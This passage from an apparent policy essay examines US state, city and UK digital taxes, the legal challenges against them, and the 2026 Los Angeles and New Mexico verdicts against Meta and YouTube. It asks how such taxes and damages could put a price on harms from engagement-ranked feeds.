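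The tax becomes a problem later, when a newcomer is large enough to threaten Meta and the tax pushes it towards subscriptions. People will pay to join a network their friends already use, but fewer of their friends will be on a newer one. Companies with other income would also have an advantage. Acemoglu and Johnson estimated that digital advertising brought in over 95% of Meta's revenue in 2024 but less than 10% of Amazon's, so Amazon could pay the tax out of its other businesses while a rival that relied on advertising could not.

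## Digital taxes that became law: Maryland, Utah, Chicago and the digital services taxes

The digital taxes that governments have passed are much lower than the 50% that Acemoglu and Johnson want. Maryland taxes digital advertising at up to 10%, Chicago charges social media companies 50 cents a month per user, and the UK takes 2% of what search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Under all three, a platform with a calm feed owes as much as an equally large one with a hostile feed. The American taxes also face lawsuits, whose objections would apply even more strongly to a state tax on harm itself.

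### What governments chose to tax

Bill Ferguson, the state senate president who sponsored Maryland's tax on digital advertising revenue, worried that internet companies would profit from people's data and impose "negative externalities" on the public, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Brooke Lierman* (2025). In 2021 the legislature overrode the governor's veto, and Maryland became the first state with such a tax.

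Maryland's tax applies to companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue and $1 million in digital advertising revenue from the state. The rate starts at 2.5% and reaches 10% once worldwide revenue passes $15 billion. The Maryland Tax Court's *Peacock TV, LLC v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026) gives the example of two companies that each sell $10 million of digital advertising in the state. The one with $100 million in worldwide revenue owes $250,000, and the one with just over $15 billion owes $1 million. Making its feed much calmer would not lower the larger company's tax, but a smaller company could move into a higher bracket by selling more phones in Japan. The tax also applied to Peacock, a television streaming service, even though the law is about the harm done by collecting data.

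Utah's tax, which starts on 1 January 2027, is narrower. The rate is 4.7% of Utah revenue from targeted advertising. It applies only to companies that earn at least $1 million from such advertising in Utah and $100 million worldwide, and that get at least half of their total revenue from it. The last condition probably excludes Amazon, which has many other businesses, but not Meta. According to EY's *Utah enacts new tax on targeted advertising* (2026), an advertisement counts as targeted if the company sells the space by bidding, uses individual data profiles to deliver the advertisement, and lets the viewer respond, for example through a link.

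A company could therefore avoid the tax by giving up individual profiles, which might make its business less intrusive, but the rate is too low to make companies likely to do so. The hypothetical platform that earns 50 from advertising would owe 2.35, so it would give up profiles only if it could still earn more than 47.65 without them.

Chicago instead taxes social media companies by their number of users. Since 1 January 2026, a company has owed 50 cents a month for each Chicago consumer whose data it gathers, beyond the first 100,000. A platform with a million such consumers owes $450,000 a month, or $5.4 million a year. In June, The Center Square's *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan* (2026) reported that the city had raised its forecast for the year from $31 million to $49.2 million. That is equivalent to about 8.2 million taxable users,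 roughly three times the city's population, because a person who uses several large platforms counts once for each.

The campus experiment with TikTok gave some reason to discourage use of the app, but Chicago charges the company and the apps are still free, so users have no new reason to leave. The company owes the same 50 cents for someone who opens the app once a month as for someone who watches for five hours a day, so if it tried to reduce its bill, it would do best to shed its lightest users.

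Illinois has since adopted statewide versions of both kinds of tax. Grant Thornton's *Illinois enacts taxes on digital markets, social media, digital assets* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed them into law on 16 June 2026, as the state faced a deficit of about $2.2 billion. From January 2027, companies with more than $1 million in targeted advertising revenue from Illinois will owe 10% of that revenue. Social media platforms will also pay a monthly fee that rises from 10 cents for each user above 100,000 to 25 cents above 500,000 and 50 cents above a million. A large platform could then owe $1 a month in combined state and city charges for a Chicago resident who uses it.

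The statute does not define "user", so a person with three accounts might count once or three times. The fee per user also rises with a platform's size, which favours splitting platforms up. A platform with a million Illinois users owes $165,000 a month, but two with 500,000 each owe $80,000 in total.

A smaller Utah levy comes closest, among enacted American levies, to taxing harmful content. Since 1 October 2026, websites that must verify visitors' ages because they carry material considered harmful to minors have owed 2% of what customers pay for access. A site that gives the same material away and sells advertising has no such payments to tax, so the levy slightly favours advertising over subscriptions. This is the opposite of what Romer intends and what Acemoglu and Johnson intend.

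Outside the United States, several countries have a digital services tax, a national tax on the revenue that large technology companies earn from users in that country. The UK introduced its tax in April 2020 for groups whose taxed services earn more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million in the UK. According to the government's *Digital Services Tax Review*, the tax is meant to make companies pay UK tax that reflects the value they derive from British users. It is meant to be temporary, until countries agree on how to share the right to tax such companies.

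The UK tax raised £944 million in the financial year 2025–26, up 17% from £808 million a year earlier (Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes*, 2026). Only 32 companies paid it (Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises*, 2026). The UK's fiscal watchdog expects revenue to reach £1.4 billion by 2030–31. This growth is good news for a tax meant to raise money, but such a fast-growing tax base would be a bad sign if the government had designed the tax to shrink a harmful activity.

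| Levy | Rate | What increases the bill | Main challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 2.5–10% of digital advertising revenue | Advertising sales in Maryland; total revenue worldwide | Tax Court ruled against it in August 2026; state appealed |
| Utah | 4.7% of targeted advertising revenue | Advertising sales in Utah | Lawsuit, July 2026 |
| Illinois advertising tax | 10% of targeted advertising revenue | Advertising sales in Illinois | Lawsuit, September 2026 |
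| Illinois platform fee | 10–50 cents a month per user | Number of users | Lawsuit, September 2026 |
| Chicago | 50 cents a month per user | Number of users | Lawsuit, March 2026 |
| UK | 2% of revenue from three kinds of service | Revenue from UK users | US trade finding, January 2021 |

### Is a banner advertisement like a billboard?

The main legal obstacle for American states is the Internet Tax Freedom Act. Congress passed it in 1998 as a three-year pause on certain taxes, extended it five times and made it permanent in 2016. The act bars states and cities from taxing an online transaction unless they also tax "similar" transactions made by other means. Maryland taxes digital advertising but has no statewide tax on advertisements in newspapers, on billboards or on broadcast television, so the case depended on whether such advertisements are similar to those on a website.

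The Maryland Tax Court, which is an administrative agency despite its name, heard four days of testimony on this question in July 2025. The state's expert, the marketing professor Kenneth Wilbur, argued that digital advertising is different because software sells and places it automatically, often using data about the viewer, and learns from the response. Robert Palmatier, a marketing professor testifying for Peacock, replied that the technology is new but the aim is the same. Asked which of several vehicles, including a helicopter and a horse and cart, did not belong, Palmatier said they were all similar forms of transport, while Wilbur would not agree that a horse was similar to a race car.

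On 14 August 2026 the Tax Court ruled for Apple, Google and Peacock. It treated purpose as the most important consideration, and found that digital and traditional advertisements have the same purpose of getting people to buy or do something. It held that differences in business models were irrelevant because the act is about transactions.

This test makes it harder for any state to tax an externality, because a court that compares only what the advertiser is trying to achieve doesn't consider the harm to third parties. Leaded and unleaded petrol have the same purpose, but a government that taxes leaded petrol more heavily does so because of its emissions. The argument for taxing targeted advertising is similar. A billboard and a video advertisement may sell the same shoes, but only the video advertisement gives a platform a reason to keep someone scrolling through angry posts.

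Another court could read the act differently. The Tax Court conceded that similarity might be "a close question in the abstract", and earlier rulings had gone both ways. *Ad Infinitum* (Megally, Wingfield and Enriquez, 2026) recounts that in 2013 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down an obligation on retailers that used online marketing, because the state imposed nothing comparable on those using print or broadcast advertising. But an Illinois appeals court upheld Chicago's amusement tax on streaming in 2019, and a Washington court upheld a tax on a digital research library in 2020.

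Maryland also argued that Congress may not order a state legislature not to pass a tax, and that the act gives private companies no right to sue. The Tax Court answered that Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, and that the companies were claiming refunds under Maryland law and citing the act as the reason, rather than suing under the act itself.

Maryland appealed in September (MediaPost, *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax*, 2026). The state had collected about $535.5 million by the end of July but had not spent it because of the litigation (Avalara, 2026). After more than four years, the tax had not paid for any public services, and companies still could not be sure its rate would last.

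### Taxing a company for its size elsewhere

The Tax Court also objected to Maryland's use of worldwide revenue to set the rate of its tax on advertising sold in the state. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, a state may not tax business done outside its borders or favour its own companies. The court found that Maryland was in effect taxing activity elsewhere, and that few if any Maryland companies were large enough to pay. The state argued that the same thresholds applied to everyone, but the court was not persuaded. It also found a violation of due process for much the same reasons, though it rejected Peacock's claim that the tax interfered with foreign trade policy.

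This objection is easier to deal with than the one about similarity. Illinois charges a flat 10% on targeted advertising and has no worldwide threshold. A state that wanted to charge large platforms more could probably base the rate on revenue earned in the state, which would also better indicate how many of its residents the platform reaches.

Utah kept a worldwide threshold. The Utah Taxpayers Association sued on 28 July 2026. *Utah's Targeted Advertising Tax Heads to Court* (The National Law Review, 2026), by the association's lawyers, says that no company based in Utah meets the thresholds, so smaller local firms go untaxed while larger outsiders pay tax on the same activity. It also argues that Utah's definition of targeted advertising in practice covers only the internet, although it includes delivery "by any means". A further claim relies on a separate ban on taxing internet access,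 which the federal act defines to include certain video clips. This looks like the most ambitious of the suit's four claims, because states could tax very little online if a tax on video advertisements counted as a tax on access.

The Tax Court suggested in a footnote that Maryland might have done better to tax traditional advertising too, or to charge a uniform sales tax on all advertising. Washington state has come closest to this by applying its general sales tax to both digital and nondigital advertising, although Alston & Bird's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax* (2026) warns that the state's exemption for outdoor advertising could cause similar problems. Opponents have already challenged Washington's tax under the federal act too.

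A uniform tax on all advertising would be easier to defend in court but even less connected to harm. It would tax a printed advertisement in a parish newsletter the same way as a video advertisement between angry posts. It would also remove the small advantage that a tax on digital advertising gives to media without an engagement-ranked feed.

The two bills in Congress that would tax digital advertising at up to 50% don't face these problems, because the Internet Tax Freedom Act restricts states and cities, and the limits on state taxation of interstate commerce don't bind Congress. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, still applies to Congress.

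### Taxing some speakers and not others

In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. *Illinois’ Social Media Tax Is A Modern Stamp Act* (Masnick, 2026) quotes the Court's reasoning that a legislature that raises a tax on everyone has to face everyone's complaints, but if it can tax the press alone, it can use the threat of a crippling tax to discourage criticism.

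Four years later the Supreme Court rejected an Arkansas sales tax that exempted religious, professional, trade and sports magazines. Officials had to examine what a magazine published to decide whether it owed the tax.

Maryland ran into this second problem by trying to help the press. It exempted broadcasters and companies "primarily" engaged in news, but not those that mainly republish other people's material. The Tax Court found "news" and "primarily" too vague, and thought that a publication might avoid certain content to keep its exemption. Maryland argued that the exemption protected the press, and relied on a 1991 decision in which the Supreme Court let Arkansas tax cable television while exempting newspapers, because the tax did not threaten particular ideas. The Tax Court was not persuaded. But it suggested that another court could remove the exemption and keep the rest of the tax,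 and that an exemption for nonprofits might have been lawful.

Illinois has copied much of the exemption, including the word "primarily". On 11 September 2026 NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google, X, TikTok and Snap, challenged both of the state's new taxes. Paul Taske, NetChoice's litigation director, says the taxes single out particular publishers and speakers for worse treatment (Talamonti, 2026, *Illinois sued over digital tax, fee*). The state calls the per-user charge a fee, but Taske says that legislators discussed it as a tax and that the name makes no difference.

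The argument seems strong against the news exemption but less certain against a tax on platforms in general. A tax on every large social network, whatever people post there, resembles the cable tax that the Supreme Court upheld in 1991. But if its thresholds leave only a few companies paying, it also resembles the newspaper tax that the Court struck down in 1983.

A levy on hostile posts would be harder to defend than any of these taxes, because officials would have to judge the content of posts, whereas in Maryland they only had to decide whether a business was mainly a news company. American constitutional law therefore favours taxes that don't depend on content, such as those on revenue or user numbers, but these give a company no direct reason to make its feed less hostile.

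Chicago calls its charge on social media an amusement tax. In its earlier case against the city, NetChoice argues that people use social media for many things besides amusement, and that the tax depends on data collection rather than on how much anyone engages with content (Reed Smith's *NetChoice is first to challenge Chicago’s Social Media Amusement Tax*). Charging for each hour of use instead would answer part of that objection and tax something closer to compulsive use.

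### Who ends up paying

A Baltimore business group warned Maryland's legislature that technology companies would pass the cost of the tax on to struggling local firms. Lawmakers responded by forbidding companies to pass it on through a "separate fee, surcharge, or line-item" on a customer's bill.

The Fourth Circuit struck down that rule on 15 August 2025 because it restricted what companies could tell their customers about a tax. The rule would have done little for advertisers anyway, since a company could still have added the whole cost to its ordinary prices as long as it did not show the tax separately. Judge Julius Richardson, who wrote the opinion, doubted that a law could prevent this without freezing prices.

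In Europe, companies have openly added charges for digital taxes. Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2% in September 2020. That November, Google added a 2% fee to advertisements shown in the UK and a 5% fee to those shown in Austria, which taxes digital advertising at 5%. These increases matched the tax rates, but that does not by itself show that customers paid the entire tax.

That conclusion may be wrong for advertising sold by auction. Suppose a bakery will pay up to £1 for a click, including any fee, and that winning bidders pay what they bid. Before the fee, the bakery bids £1. With a 2% fee, it bids 98p and still pays about £1, of which about 2p goes to the government. Google keeps 98p instead of £1, so it bears the tax even though the fee appears on the bakery's bill. If the bakery keeps bidding £1, it pays £1.02 and bears the tax itself. An economist would therefore need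 to know how bids changed to measure pass-through. Amazon sets the fees its sellers pay, so they could not offset a fee by bidding less, although some could sell elsewhere.

The British government's *Digital services tax review report* records that some companies changed their prices to pass on part of the tax, but does not say how much. In 2019 the consultancy Deloitte Taj forecast that consumers would bear 55% of France's new digital services tax, businesses that used the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies 5%. An industry lobby group commissioned that forecast before the tax took effect, so it is weak evidence of who paid.

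Pass-through affects the platform's incentives as well as fairness. If advertisers bear the whole tax and buy just as much advertising, the platform earns as much as before from every minute of attention, so it has no new reason to change its ranking or its business model. If the platform bears the tax, it has more reason to look for other income, though at 2% the reason is still slight.

### Tariffs against digital taxes

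A country that taxes large technology companies also risks retaliation from the United States, where most of the largest are based. In January 2021 the US government found that the British tax was unreasonable or discriminatory and burdened American commerce (CCIA, 2026). That June it announced 25% tariffs on some goods from six countries with such taxes, including the UK and Austria, and immediately suspended them to allow time for negotiations.

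The threats became more effective in 2025. India abolished its 6% tax on online advertising from 1 April, while seeking a trade deal with Washington. New Zealand dropped a planned tax in May. On 27 June Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. Canada announced two days later, just before the first payments were due, that it would repeal the tax. Britain and France kept theirs. According to CCIA, the technology industry group that also commissioned the French forecast, Britain's latest receipts were nearly 10% higher than France's 2024 receipts.

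Retaliation changes who bears the cost of a tax. If the United States puts a tariff on Scotch whisky because of a British tax on Google, distillers pay for a policy that has nothing to do with them. A government would have to subtract such losses from the tax's benefits, which are mainly the money raised in the case of a 2% revenue tax that does not change the feed.

A levy based on harm might be easier to defend as a domestic safety measure, especially if it also applied to TikTok and other non-American companies. But if Meta and Google paid most of it, American officials would probably still object. Rates as high as Popa-Wyatt's would give them more reason to object.

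### Has any feed changed?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether any of these taxes changed how a platform ranks posts or how much its users engage. The British review notes that use of the taxed services has kept growing, but it might have grown faster without the tax. Total use also does not show what kinds of posts people saw.

There is little reason to expect a tax of a few per cent to change a platform's ranking. Even a much heavier tax left the invented platform's ranking unchanged. A real platform's costs could make a tax affect its ranking, but at such a low rate the effect would usually be slight.

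State and city taxes also give companies little reason to change their products. Chicago has less than 1% of the country's population, so a company that changed its ranking system nationwide to reduce its Chicago tax would lose far more than it saved. It could write different software for Chicago, but neither Chicago's tax nor Maryland's rewards it for doing so. Companies challenging a tax may also prefer to pay it and wait for a refund rather than rebuild their business around it.

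The taxes due to start in Illinois and Utah in January 2027 would make a reasonable test of whether such taxes change how companies rank feeds. Researchers could use a browser extension, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X, to record feeds in those states and neighbouring ones before and after the taxes begin. The comparison would miss the effect of a tax that led companies to change their ranking everywhere, but taxes this small seem unlikely to do that.

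### A charge that a company can avoid by signing a contract

Australia's plan is more explicitly meant to change what companies do. In December 2024 its government announced a charge on large social media and search companies to encourage them to make deals to pay news publishers. Companies could reduce the charge by making these deals. The government was responding to a weakness in a 2021 law on payments for news, which a platform could avoid by removing news from its service.

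At a rate of 2.5%, for example, a company with 2 billion Australian dollars in local advertising revenue would owe 50 million. If each dollar paid to publishers reduced the bill by a dollar, the company would lose the same amount either way and might not bother to negotiate. If each dollar reduced the bill by $1.50, the company could cancel the whole charge with deals worth about 33 million, saving about 17 million. Removing news would no longer help, because the company would owe the charge anyway.

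The charge depends on payments to publishers, so it gives a company no reason to make its feed less hostile. A publisher that depended on the platform's traffic could still write whatever headlines the ranking favoured. But a government could use the same structure to encourage a calmer feed, by charging every large platform and reducing the bill for those that adopted an agreed ranking. Companies would then have a reason to show inspectors their software, because they would have to do so to claim the reduction. However, officials can check a signed contract and a bank transfer far more easily than whether a feed has become less hostile.

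## Liability for addictive design: the 2026 verdicts against social media companies

Courts can make a company pay for harm without a new tax. In March 2026, two American juries did so a day apart, one in New Mexico against Meta and one in Los Angeles against Meta and Google's YouTube. Both cases were about features that keep children on an app, so they came closer to targeting the ranking objective than any tax now in force.

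### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury deliberated for more than 40 hours. The jury found both companies negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. Ten jurors sided with her on every question and two sided with the companies, according to Good Morning America.

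The jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70% of it. Because the jury also found malice, it could add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) puts these at $2.1 million for Meta and $900,000 for YouTube. Meta therefore owes $4.2 million in all.

In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

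The case matters mainly because of the similar lawsuits that follow it. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) describes it as the first of thousands. It was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the rest are worth. Meta settled the second Los Angeles bellwether during jury selection in late October, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

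The harm in K.G.M.'s case fell mostly on K.G.M. herself, so it resembles an internality, although a small child has much less choice over her habits than an adult does. New Mexico's case also covered costs to people who were not using the apps.

### Getting past Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If a stranger's video harms a child, her parents can sue the stranger but usually not the platform. The plaintiffs therefore blamed features the companies had built themselves, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications and recommendation algorithms. They argued that a company is responsible for an app's defective design regardless of who uses it, just as a carmaker is responsible for bad brakes.

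Several courts had already accepted versions of this argument. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) relies on three of their decisions. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit claiming that a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's algorithmic recommendation of a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died trying the challenge, because the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. In 2025 Nevada's highest court let a case against TikTok proceed because it concerned a duty to provide a reasonably safe app rather than a failure to remove posts.

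The speed filter is the easiest of these cases because it could tempt someone to drive too fast even if nobody ever posted anything. Endless scrolling is harder because it wouldn't keep anyone up at night if the posts were blank. A company can therefore argue that the harm still comes from other people's content and that the plaintiffs have only relabelled it as design. This seems a fair objection to claims about the feed itself, but it is much weaker against claims about a notification that wakes a child at night.

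The TikTok ruling also creates a problem for plaintiffs. If a recommendation is the company's own expression, the company may lose its protection under Section 230 but gain some under the First Amendment. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging posts can be protected expression, but left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A feed ranked purely for engagement is close to that kind, so the companies' free speech defence may depend on how much editorial judgement they can show in their ranking.

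### New Mexico's polluting factory

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for misleading the public about the dangers to children on its platforms and for creating a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as the right to clean air. The state can sue over one without identifying a particular victim.

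The jury heard the first claim. Judge Bryan Biedscheid told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim himself in August. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but not to close. The judge accepted the comparison but used it against the company, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its pollution.

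Some of this harm clearly fell on third parties. School leaders testified that students' social media use took up class time and that Instagram had made bullying and fighting worse. A psychiatrist described children sleeping in hospital corridors while they waited for a bed. The police also received reports from Meta of suspected child abuse that no employee had read. Officers needed a warrant to look at about 75% of Meta's reports for New Mexico, and an investigator called most of the company's reports "junk tips". Meta saved the cost of human reviewers while the police and courts did the extra work, which makes this an unusually clear example of an externality.

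Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. He shortened the 15-year plan proposed by the state's expert to five years, because a longer plan would have made Meta pay for harm that did not yet exist. He also reduced the sum to reflect Meta's market share, but did not state the figure he used. Other companies clearly contributed to the harm. In 2024, half of American teenagers used Instagram daily, while 57% used TikTok and 73% used YouTube.

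Meta argued that shared responsibility should limit its liability. The judge relied on a California ruling against lead paint makers, which held that a company can be liable for a nuisance if it was a substantial factor in causing it, even if others contributed. That makes public nuisance much better suited to diffuse harm than an ordinary injury claim.

### How much of the harm did the apps cause?

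Meta's main defence in both cases was that nobody can trace a teenager's depression to an app. After the Los Angeles verdict, its spokeswoman called teenage mental health "profoundly complex" (Fox News (2026)). In New Mexico, three of its experts testified that studies do not definitively show that social media causes mental illness.

The most precise estimate on the other side came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science, who analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's schoolchildren. After adjusting for other influences recorded in the survey, he concluded that 21% of the children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health problem would have had none without social media. For symptoms of depression, the figure was 26%.

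Biedscheid found this persuasive and thought Meta's experts had looked at the evidence too narrowly. The experts' doubts still deserve some weight. Teenagers may turn to their phones because they are already unhappy, and an analyst can adjust only for what a survey measured. Adults who left Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election felt only slightly better. That result doesn't contradict Ward's estimates for children, but it makes 26% look high.

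Meta's internal documents are stronger evidence of what the company knew than of how much harm it did. A 2018 report described autoplay, endless scrolling and some notifications as "addictive-like". In 2022 Meta estimated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. Another presentation had arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent.

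A court can hold a company liable if it was a substantial factor in the harm, but to set a price, the court also needs to know how much the company contributed. Ward's percentages also describe social media in general, so Meta's share depends on the market-share adjustment.

### When damages are the right price

In the earlier example, a platform earns 10*w* − 0.5*w*² from a ranking weight of *w* and does 4*w* of harm to others. Full liability leads it to choose *w* = 6, the best level for society, but only because victims can sue and win.

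The economist Steven Shavell set out when liability works well in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. It works badly if victims are unlikely to sue, which tends to happen when harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace. It also works badly if the firm could not pay for all the harm it might do. It has an advantage over regulation if firms know more than officials about the risks and the cost of reducing them, because a firm that expects to pay for harm will use that knowledge itself.

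The last condition favours liability for social media, since Meta understands its ranking far better than any agency does. Meta can also afford to pay. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) gives its 2025 profit as about $60 billion, so the $942 million it owes in this New Mexico case equals less than six days' profit, and its share of the K.G.M. award about 37 minutes' profit. But a small company whose app suddenly became popular might go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm.

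These sums could become large if other states won too. New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, so $942 million is roughly $450 per resident. At that rate, awards across the whole country would total about $150 billion, or two and a half years of Meta's profit.

The condition least likely to hold is that victims sue. Suppose only one-tenth of the harm leads to payment, because most people never connect the harm to the app or never find a lawyer. The expected charge is then 0.4 per unit instead of 4, and the platform chooses *w* = 9.6. Harm falls only from 40 to 38.4.

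A negligence rule can work with fewer successful suits, because a careful firm pays nothing. If courts treat any *w* above 6 as negligent, a platform that stays at 6 keeps its whole profit of 42. If one-tenth of the harm leads to payment, the platform still earns more by ignoring the standard, since it would keep about 46 after damages at 9.6. Complying becomes more profitable once slightly more than a fifth of the harm leads to payment. This assumes that a negligent firm is liable for all the harm it causes, including harm that a careful firm would also have caused.

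It also requires the court to choose the right standard and tell companies what it is. The K.G.M. jury answered yes to each question about negligence and failure to warn. Meta's engineers can learn from those answers that their design was careless, but not what value of *w* would have been careful enough.

### Multiplying the damages

The textbook remedy for harm that never leads to a lawsuit is to multiply the damages in the lawsuits that succeed. If one-tenth of the harm leads to payment, courts should award ten times the harm, which brings the expected charge back to 4.

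| Share of harm that leads to payment | Damages as a multiple of harm | Expected charge per unit | Platform picks *w* | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 in 20 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 in 5 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The last two rows show what happens if the court misjudges the share of harm that leads to payment. If that share is one-fifth and the court still multiplies by ten, the platform cuts *w* to 2 and society gains no more than it would with no rule. Large awards make this mistake more likely because they attract lawyers, who bring more cases and so increase the share.

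American law also limits the multiplier. Punitive damages in the K.G.M. case equalled the compensation, for a total multiple of 2. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards would be constitutional if punitive damages were ten or more times the compensation. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation give a total multiple of 10, so the example only just fits within that guidance. A 2007 decision is a bigger obstacle because it forbids juries to use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and the economist's multiplier is meant to account for the harm to those people.

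A multiplied award also gives one plaintiff money for thousands of other people's injuries. New Mexico's fund avoids this by paying for treatment across the state. A government that sues on behalf of everyone can in principle recover damages for the whole harm in a single case, so it needs no multiplier.

### What changed in the apps

Biedscheid found that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for teenagers during the case. This is the best available sign that liability changed Meta's design, though legislators were also pressing the company then.

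His decree also requires Meta to make changes for users under 18. It must stop most notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes unless a parent agrees to show it, and limit each teenager to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together. This time limit is a loose quota on use. It allows about three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users, such as the 1% of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook who spent at least 290 minutes a day there. They could also move to TikTok when their time ran out.

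To address compulsive use, the judge largely adopted measures that Meta had proposed. PBS notes that the changes apply only to children in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for introducing them, and that the company has said it will appeal.

Biedscheid accepted that maximising engagement harmed teenagers, but he ordered no change to Meta's algorithms, autoplay or endless scrolling. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified for the state, had said that Meta could give its algorithms other goals, such as well-being or education, or ask users more often what they value. Biedscheid called the state's requests on algorithms "vague and aspirational" and thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. He also worried about restricting features that the whole industry uses when only Meta was in court, and said that legislatures should deal with those features.

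Even if judges are unwilling to order a change to a ranking, liability can still lead the company to make one if it expects to pay less as a result. Neither New Mexico sum gives Meta much reason to expect that. The $375 million penalty was for failing to inform people, so Meta might avoid another by giving clearer warnings without changing the feed. The $567 million is for harm that already exists, so changing the feed next year will not reduce it. Only the prospect of further judgments would give Meta a reason to lower *w*, and further judgments are uncertain while the appeals continue.

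### Could anyone sue over polarisation?

An ordinary lawsuit over polarisation would fail for several reasons. K.G.M. could describe her own depression, but no plaintiff could show a jury how much a hostile parliament had harmed them personally. Courts compensate people for illness, lost money or damaged property, but not for colder feelings towards the other party's voters. Causation would also be harder to prove. Ward attributed about a fifth of the relevant cases to social media, whereas leaving Facebook reversed only about 3.5% of the long-run growth in affective polarisation. A jury might reasonably decide that such a small effect does not make social media a substantial factor.

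A public nuisance claim removes the first of these obstacles because the state sues on behalf of the community. New Mexico's statute covers anything injurious to public "health, safety, morals or welfare", and Biedscheid held that a nuisance does not have to involve land or a shared physical resource. An ambitious attorney general could claim that engagement ranking injures public welfare by making politics more hostile.

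A claim over polarisation would run into trouble at the remedy stage. Notifications and like counts do some of the harm to teenagers, so a court can reduce that harm without changing the feed. With polarisation, the harm comes mainly from which posts the feed promotes, and many of those posts are political speech. A fund would not help much either, because nobody knows how to estimate the cost of treating hostility the way health economists do for a course of therapy. Most state attorneys general also win office in partisan elections, and voters would suspect one who sued over divisive posts of targeting particular posts.

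Other courts may reject even New Mexico's version of nuisance. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend public nuisance law to the sale of legal products. In 2025, however, a federal appeals court decided that West Virginia law allows courts to order payments to remedy the harm from opioids.

New Mexico has won far more money by a different route, consumer-protection law. In a separate case about privacy and other promises, a jury found in September that Meta and its leaders had made 26 misleading statements, some of them about how Facebook handled hate speech and misinformation. The jury multiplied the statements by their potential audience in the state and counted about 43.9 million violations. At $5,000 each, the maximum penalty was $219.5 billion, which the judge, Francis Mathew, reduced to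 $25 billion in October (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The reduced penalty is about five months of Meta's profit.

This penalty may be reduced or overturned. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) quotes law professors who doubt that the state can count people who never saw the statements, or count the same person repeatedly. Meta says that New Mexico did not prove the company had misled a single consumer, and that so large a penalty would violate constitutional limits on fines. These objections seem strong, because the penalty comes to nearly $12,000 for every resident of the state, and 46 other states and two territories settled their own cases for a combined $459 million.

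Even if the penalty stands, it puts a price on Meta's statements rather than on what its feed did. The cheapest way for a company to avoid another penalty is to promise less about hate speech, because a platform that openly told users it promoted whatever provoked them would not have deceived them.

The tobacco settlement of 1998 shows how lawsuits can produce something closer to a Pigouvian tax. The largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, in annual payments that rise and fall with the number of cigarettes sold. They soon raised prices by about 45 cents a pack. The opioid settlements mostly set fixed sums, which a company owes regardless of how it behaves afterwards.

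States that settle with social media companies could copy the tobacco formula and tie the payments to hours of teenage use. To do the same for polarisation, they would need a measure of hostility as good as cigarette counts are for smoking, and would have to persuade the companies to accept it.

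## Rules on what a feed may optimise: China, the EU, New York and Australia

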